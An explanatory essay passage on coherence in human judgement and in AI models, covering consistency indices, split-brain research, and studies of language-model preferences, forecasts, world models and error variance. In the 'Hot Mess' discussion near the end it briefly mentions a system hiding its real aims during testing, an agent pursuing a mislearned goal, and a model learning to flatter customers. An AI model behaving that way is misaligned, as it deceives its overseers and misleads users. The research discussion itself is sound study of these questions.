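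Adults also make perceptual errors. If two boxes of different sizes weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier, although averaging the felt weight with the expectation that small things are light should make it feel lighter. In 2018, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed many other cases in which people perform worse than the best possible. The experiment with the ridge shows that people can combine evidence almost perfectly in one well-practised task, but we can't assume from it that they do so in perception generally.

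### Scoring a shopper

To find out whether incoherence makes people worse off, researchers need a measure of it that they can compare with how people's lives go. Economists often use the critical cost efficiency index, which Sydney Afriat devised to score the consistency of purchases. Suppose that Pia has $10 to spend on fruit on each of two days:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys for $10 | Cost of the other day's basket |
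|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples and 4 pears | $5 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 5 apples | $8 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket for half of what she spent, so she seems to prefer Monday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and had $2 left over, which suggests the opposite. The index measures how far an economist would have to shrink her budgets to remove the conflict. If she had had slightly less than $8 on Tuesday instead of $10, she could not have afforded Monday's basket, and her choice would no longer suggest that she prefers Tuesday's. Her index is therefore 0.8, while a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. Economists often read a score of 0.8 as a sign that someone may be wasting as much as a fifth of her money.

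Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman used the index in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), a study of 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account, chosen at random with equal odds, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each time. The average score was 0.88. Among people with similar incomes, education and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth.

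This is some of the best evidence that incoherence is costly, but it is a correlation. People who pay close attention may both score higher and look after their savings better, even if inconsistent choices themselves do little harm. Wealthier people may also have had more practice with financial decisions. The result changed little when Choi and colleagues allowed for past income, attitudes to risk and personality. This makes some of these explanations less likely, but the researchers couldn't measure everything that might matter.

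Schooling can raise people's consistency scores. In 2018 Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues reported on a randomized programme in Malawi that gave girls a year of financial support for secondary school. Girls who had been offered the support made more consistent choices four years later. Testing whether consistency itself makes people richer would be very hard, because researchers would need to change it without also changing what people know or earn.

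A high score doesn't guarantee good choices either. Someone who always puts everything into the first account gets a perfect score of 1, because he acts as if he cared only about that account. Whenever the second account offers more for the same money, he could have had a bigger prize with the same chance of winning by choosing that one instead.

### Looking for the losses

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the research literature for evidence that people who break the rules of coherence lose money, or are less healthy, less happy or less accurate in their beliefs. They found very little. Psychologists have repeatedly demonstrated incoherence, but have seldom checked what happens to the people who show it.

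This counts against treating each demonstration of incoherence as proof of harm. It is weaker evidence that incoherence is harmless. Few people have looked for such harm, so it could easily have gone unnoticed, and the Dutch study is a reason to keep looking.

When experimenters do exploit people, the losses may not last. Suppose Carl prices a long shot at $6 and a safer gamble at $4, but picks the safer one when he has to choose between them. An exploiter can sell him the long shot for $6, swap it for the safer gamble, and buy that back for $4. Carl has then lost $2 and holds neither gamble. In a 1990 experiment, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made trades like these with people who had such preferences, and most stopped making the inconsistent choices after a few rounds. So money pumps can work on people, but people also learn to avoid a loss that is quick, obvious and repeated. The man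 buying extras for his car doesn't get the chance to learn this way, because he buys a car only every few years and never sees what he would have done with the $504.

Incoherent people can be more accurate than coherent ones. Nathan Berg, Guido Biele and Gerd Gigerenzer surveyed economists at a professional meeting in 2006 about the PSA test for prostate cancer. Those whose estimates satisfied Bayes's theorem were less accurate than average. The survey covered only one topic and one profession, but it is a real example of the possibility Arkes and colleagues illustrated with beliefs about HIV.

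### Two halves of a brain

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. This removes much of what keeps the brain's information consistent. Each half then receives only one side of the visual scene, and usually only the left half can speak.

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of one such patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. Asked to choose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half, which was doing the talking, had not seen the snow, so his explanation was coherent but wrong about the shovel. Gazzaniga concluded that the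 left half contains an "interpreter", which makes up explanations for whatever the person does.

Researchers disagree about whether a split-brain patient has one mind or two. Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). Both could report, in speech or with either hand, that something had appeared on either side of their view and where it was. But they couldn't reliably tell whether two things on opposite sides were the same. Pinto and colleagues inferred that each patient was a single conscious person whose perception was divided. Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and others replied that two separate minds could produce the same results. Each half of the brain has some control over both hands, some deeper pathways are still intact, and one half can pick up cues from what the other makes the body do.

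Two patients are too few to settle that question, but both sides agree that the patients fail at comparisons that other people find trivial. Such patients can still hold conversations, walk and run a household. Conflicts are usually rare, though they are more common soon after the operation, when one hand may undo buttons that the other has just fastened.

One reason is that the two halves share a body and a world. Outside the laboratory, a patient moves her eyes, so both halves soon see the same things. Their beliefs then agree because both are accurate about what they see. To make the halves disagree, experimenters have to flash a picture to one side and remove it before the eyes can move.

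The halves may also need very little direct contact. Tyler Santander and colleagues reported in 2025 that a patient who had kept only a small part of the back of the corpus callosum showed none of the usual signs of a split brain.

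## Do AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable?

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and usually also to answer questions and carry out tasks. Language models are in some ways easier to test than people or starlings, because researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, starting a new conversation each time so that it can't remember its earlier answers. Researchers have measured the coherence of models' preferences, credences and errors this way, and have studied smaller models to see whether their world models are consistent. More capable models do better on some of these measures and no better on others.

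### Fewer cycles in larger models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". A model may favour whichever option comes first, so they asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

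They then looked for cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. A model that picked at random from each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The rate was lower in models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and was below 1% in the largest models.

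Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a utility function could predict the choices. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², to allow for choices that differ from one occasion to the next. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the kayak has an average utility of 1, the horse has 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility.

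The evidence for transitivity is better than the evidence for completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign of completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't express a preferential gap, in which it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. If it chooses each option half the time, it may be indifferent or it may have a preferential gap. Adding a dollar to one option would help to tell which, because an indifferent model should then prefer that option, while a model with a gap may still have no preference.

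Larger models may also be less coherent in how they value delayed payments. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or another sum after one to 60 months, the answers of larger models fitted a hyperbolic curve better and an exponential curve worse. On an exponential curve, value shrinks by the same fraction each month, as the standard theory requires. On a hyperbolic curve, it shrinks by a larger fraction at first. If a model valued a dollar in t months at 1/(1 + 0.1t) dollars now, it would choose $1,000 now over $1,500 in six months, which it would value at $938. But if both payments were delayed by two more years, it would value them at $294 and $375 and choose the $1,500. This is the same reversal as choosing salad for next Monday and a burger for today. Mazeika and colleagues always offered one payment immediately, so they did not observe this reversal, but it follows from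 the fitted curve.

The fitted utilities were stable in other ways. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked outcomes similarly when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, changed their wording or placed them after long passages of computer code, so the pattern is unlikely to have come from one way of asking. But a stable ranking can conflict with what a model says about itself. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny any such preference when asked directly.

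The utilities also predicted behavior in other settings imperfectly. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

### Making an option better, one step at a time

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) argue that finding a utility function for a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They therefore turned outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into "ladders" of seven statements, each with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above.

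The ladder below and its results are made up for illustration. The model compares each statement with "You receive a kayak" 20 times, ten in each order.

| Step | Statement | Times chosen over the kayak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You receive a generator that hardly ever starts. | 2 of 20 |
| 2 | You receive a generator that often breaks down. | 4 of 20 |
| 3 | You receive a generator that sometimes breaks down. | 7 of 20 |
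| 4 | You receive a fairly reliable generator. | 10 of 20 |
| 5 | You receive a reliable generator. | 9 of 20 |
| 6 | You receive a very reliable generator. | 15 of 20 |
| 7 | You receive a generator that never fails. | 18 of 20 |

The model fails on this ladder because it chose the generator one fewer time at step 5 than at step 4. To pass, the number of times it chooses the generator must never fall from one step to the next, which Ajayi and colleagues call strict monotonicity. They compared each of 100 ladders with 30 other statements, which gave 3,000 results like this one for each model.

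They tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning, which means working through a problem in writing before answering:

| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60% of the time without reasoning. The highest score was 80.1%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning.

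These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles in the largest models. Suppose a model chooses the step-4 generator over the kayak 18 times out of 20, and the step-5 generator over the kayak 16 times out of 20. It fails the ladder test but has no cycle, because it still prefers both generators to the kayak. A cycle would require it to usually choose the step-4 generator over the kayak, the step-5 generator over the step-4 one, and the kayak over the step-5 generator.

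Chance can also cause a failure. If a model's real rates of choosing two neighbouring generators were 50% and 55%, and its 20 answers about each were independent, the better generator would get fewer votes nearly a third of the time. Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that removes most of the randomness from answers, so chance probably explains fewer failures than this example suggests.

A model can also pass by ignoring the improvements, because its count never falls if it always or never chooses the generator. This is sometimes sensible, since even a bad generator is better than an asteroid strike, but it makes models harder to compare. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but also the smallest share of results with a clear upward trend, 58%. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning passed far less often, yet 86.1% of its results had such a trend. Reasoning reduced that share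 in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of reasoning's apparent benefit may come from models responding less to the improvements.

The test also relies heavily on other AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, which may have given it an advantage when it took the test. Human reviewers picked out 35 for revision, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged all 146, partly on whether each step changed only the intended property. On that question, it clearly approved nine ladders, rejected 22 and reached no firm verdict on 115. The researchers kept any of those 115 that passed the other checks, so at least 91 of the final 100 lacked clear approval on this point. If a step made a generator better but also made it seem noisier, for example, a model could reasonably like it less.

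But ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the failures. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. They could usually tell which generator was better, but didn't always apply that judgment when comparing generators with kayaks.

Ajayi and colleagues found that models were least consistent on religion and personal freedom, and suggest this is because models reproduce disagreements in their training text. That may be right, but the test had only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom.

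### Forecasts that don't add up

Researchers can test a model's credences by asking it to forecast related events. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applied such checks to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, using questions based on news stories. In one check, the model gives the probability that an event will happen and, separately, the probability that it won't. In another, it answers the same question worded two ways.

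The study measures the size of a conflict by the profit a trader could guarantee himself. This works like a Dutch book, except that the trader earns money by improving the forecasts. Each forecast's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and the trader receives any rise in the total score or pays for any fall.

Take Maya's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and suppose the trader replaces both with 0.5. If it rains, his results are:

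- On the rain question, ln 0.5 − ln 0.6 = −0.182.
- On the no-rain question, where the probability given to the right answer rises from 0.4 to 0.5, ln 0.5 − ln 0.4 = +0.223.

The trader gains 0.041 in total. If it stays dry, the two results swap and he gains the same amount. No other pair of probabilities would guarantee him more, so Maya's incoherence is 0.041. Maya could have guaranteed herself an equal improvement in accuracy by being coherent, so the measure combines the two arguments against her credences.

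GPT-4o mini's average on the negation check was 0.036, a little less than Maya's, and 43% of the pairs failed the check. The study also tried repairing the forecasts with a program that asks the model related questions and adjusts its answers to fit together. The program can repeat this, using its adjusted forecasts as the starting point for the next round. After four rounds, the results were as follows:

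| What the program repaired | Negation checks failed | Rewording checks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 27% |
| Conflicts with the negation | 9% | 17% |
| Conflicts between wordings | 44% | 3% |
| Both | 6% | 2% |

Repairing one kind of conflict can make another less severe without making it less common. Making the model more consistent across wordings reduced the average size of its conflicts about negations from 0.036 to 0.024, but the model failed the negation check about as often as before. A model that gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, however the questions are worded, is perfectly consistent across wordings but still fails the negation check. A program that repaired violations of a third rule, which relates a forecast to what the model would expect on learning more, also made the conflicts about negations smaller on average but raised the share of failed checks to 53%.

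These figures show that incoherent forecasts are fairly easy to repair from outside the model if someone knows which questions to ask together. But they come from a single small model from 2024, so they don't show whether credences become more coherent as models grow.

### A taxi driver's map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained language models only on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, and the models learned to predict the next turn. Because Manhattan's map is known, the researchers could check whether a model had learned it. Their version of the map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

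The models' predicted turns were legal nearly 100% of the time. But Vafa and colleagues point out that a system can do this well with little information about its environment. In a game where two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, columns are rarely full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, therefore makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

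Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed stricter tests. If two routes end at the same corner, the same onward journeys are possible from both, so a model with a consistent map should allow the same ones. If two routes end at different corners, it should allow some journeys after one that it rules out after the other. The taxi models did badly. When the researchers drew the map that a model's routes implied, it contained streets running in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers to cross existing streets. The models also often failed to recover from forced detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models had incoherent world models.

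Later work has cast doubt on that conclusion. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the tests with start and end points that required no more planning ahead than the training routes had, so that poor planning was less likely to be mistaken for a bad map. It also used a network with 48 layers. Adding layers improved performance substantially, but widening them hardly helped. If coherence improves with size, the improvement may therefore depend on which part of the system grows.

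In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of one of the 2024 models, which had learned from random routes. They found a distinct pattern of activity for almost every intersection, and the model used these patterns. When they changed its record of the taxi's position to a corner next to the destination, it next made the turn that would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. An experiment like this can establish that a model uses such patterns, which is hard to do with theorems about behaviour, as Thobani's objection implies.

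The evidence for streets is weaker. When the researchers activated an intersection's pattern and then gave the model a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most in 76.6% of cases and was among the five that grew most in 93.3%.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model went wrong because it lost track of the taxi's position. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the pattern for the taxi's true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the true one. Many of these mistakes do no harm because intersections with similar patterns tend to have the same legal turns, and the model often recovers within a few moves.

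The model faced this difficulty much more often in Vafa and colleagues' tests than in training. The start and end points were typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in training. The model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of these rides, and on 25.6% when the researchers replaced most of its choices with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. In the most common type of failure, strengthening the signal for the true position cut the probability the model gave to illegal turns by about three-quarters.

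Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same corner. The model had the correct position at the end of both routes in every pair, including 94 that failed Vafa and colleagues' test. So inconsistent behaviour doesn't prove that a system's beliefs conflict.

The theorem about general agents shows that good performance implies an accurate world model, but the taxi model shows that an accurate world model doesn't guarantee good performance. The taxi model's abilities also developed at different times. During the training run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, it learned which turns were legal and the direction of the destination before it learned to track its position precisely.

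### Are the errors consistent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They wanted to know whether failures of future AI systems would look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a series of accidents. They split a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100:

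| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 half the time, 120 half the time | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 90 half the time, 110 half the time | 0 | 100 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this measure suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

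Their most robust finding is that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, they split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The answers with more reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

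That comparison is useful, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic. For some questions, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while longer arguments can lead to any of them. The question itself would then make longer attempts vary more, whichever model was answering.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The larger ones got closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

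Averaging several answers makes errors more consistent because it reduces variance without changing bias. In the second row of the table, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 100 to 25 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect with o4-mini. But a system that acts in the world can't always repeat an action and average the results, because it may be unable to undo the first attempt.

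"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. In its example, an AI running a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown.

### What the ratio leaves out

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum writer, RobertM, objects that error-incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't depend on how large the errors are. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 100, and its successor has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9. The successor is better at hitting its target, since total error has fallen from 200 to 10, but error-incoherence has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. A broken model that gives the same wrong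 answer to everything has an error-incoherence of 0.

RobertM accepts that the paper could have reported an honest result about the length of tasks, but he thinks its claims about model size emphasized the exceptions. He adds that a system hiding its real aims during a test could look friendly and make only inconsistent errors. Another participant points out that variation is sometimes the best policy. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always makes the same move is easy to beat, so the best strategy is to choose at random.

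One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. The author agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligent systems. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence" for the measure.

A defender of the paper argues that the measure is still relevant to how AI systems might go wrong. A very capable system that had learned the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. For example, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right instead. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system isn't competently pursuing a wrong goal.

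This is a fair point, but the evidence for it is weak. The tests had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had not meaningfully rewarded anything other than correct answers. They expect that where training does reward the wrong thing, bias could become the main source of error as models become more capable. For instance, a system trained to win customers' approval might learn to flatter them consistently.

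Variance didn't have to make up a larger share of the error on long tasks, because a difficult question may have a plausible wrong answer that a model gives every time. Another participant thinks the finding is trivial, since harder tasks produce more mistakes and nothing makes a wrong goal more common, but consistent errors needn't come from wrong goals.

### Relative and absolute coherence

A participant in the same discussion proposed a more useful distinction between absolute and relative coherence. Absolute coherence is a system's ability to combine many things towards an end. Relative coherence is how well the system's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. The participant suggested that Google has less relative coherence now than when it had fewer than ten employees. It can do far more now, but its departments probably duplicate and obstruct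 one another's work in ways that a tiny company's staff would not.

Learning can also increase absolute coherence while reducing relative coherence. A student who memorizes a new theorem can solve more problems, but she may not see how it relates to the rest of what she knows. The models that could rank two generators but didn't always apply the ranking to kayaks have a similar fault.

A system may also have good reason to leave such faults alone. Another participant observes that removing inconsistencies takes effort away from the system's goals, so a more intelligent agent could still defeat a less intelligent one that is more coherent. Lieder and Griffiths' account of limited minds leads to the same expectation.

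Critics of *The Hot Mess of AI* argue that absolute coherence must grow with capability, because nobody can complete a long project without keeping its parts in order. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a 100-step task, a model can make such mistakes on at most about 0.69% of steps to succeed half the time. For a 1,000-step task, the limit is about 0.069%.

AI systems have improved greatly by this standard. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If uncorrected mistakes are equally likely at every point in a task, their rate fell about 90-fold between the two models. In March, METR corrected its figures for recent models,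 lowering them by up to 20%, which would still leave a fall of more than 70-fold.

In May, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours or more. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher. A model that finishes such a task on one attempt may fail on the next, and its own working time may differ from a person's.

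A model can therefore complete longer tasks even as its errors become less consistent. If it fails on one long task in ten, in a different way each time, its error-incoherence is close to 1, but it has carried out the other nine coherently. Its failures may still be dangerous, and their variety makes them harder to predict.

Most of the models in these studies are no longer the most capable. Mazeika and colleagues published their results in February 2025, and Hägele and colleagues used models that were leading that summer. The newest models Ajayi and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2026.

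It is also unclear whether recent models manage longer tasks by making fewer mistakes or by making as many and correcting more of them. METR's task lengths can't distinguish these possibilities, because both lead to more finished tasks. The difference would matter when a model takes an action it can't undo, such as sending a payment.
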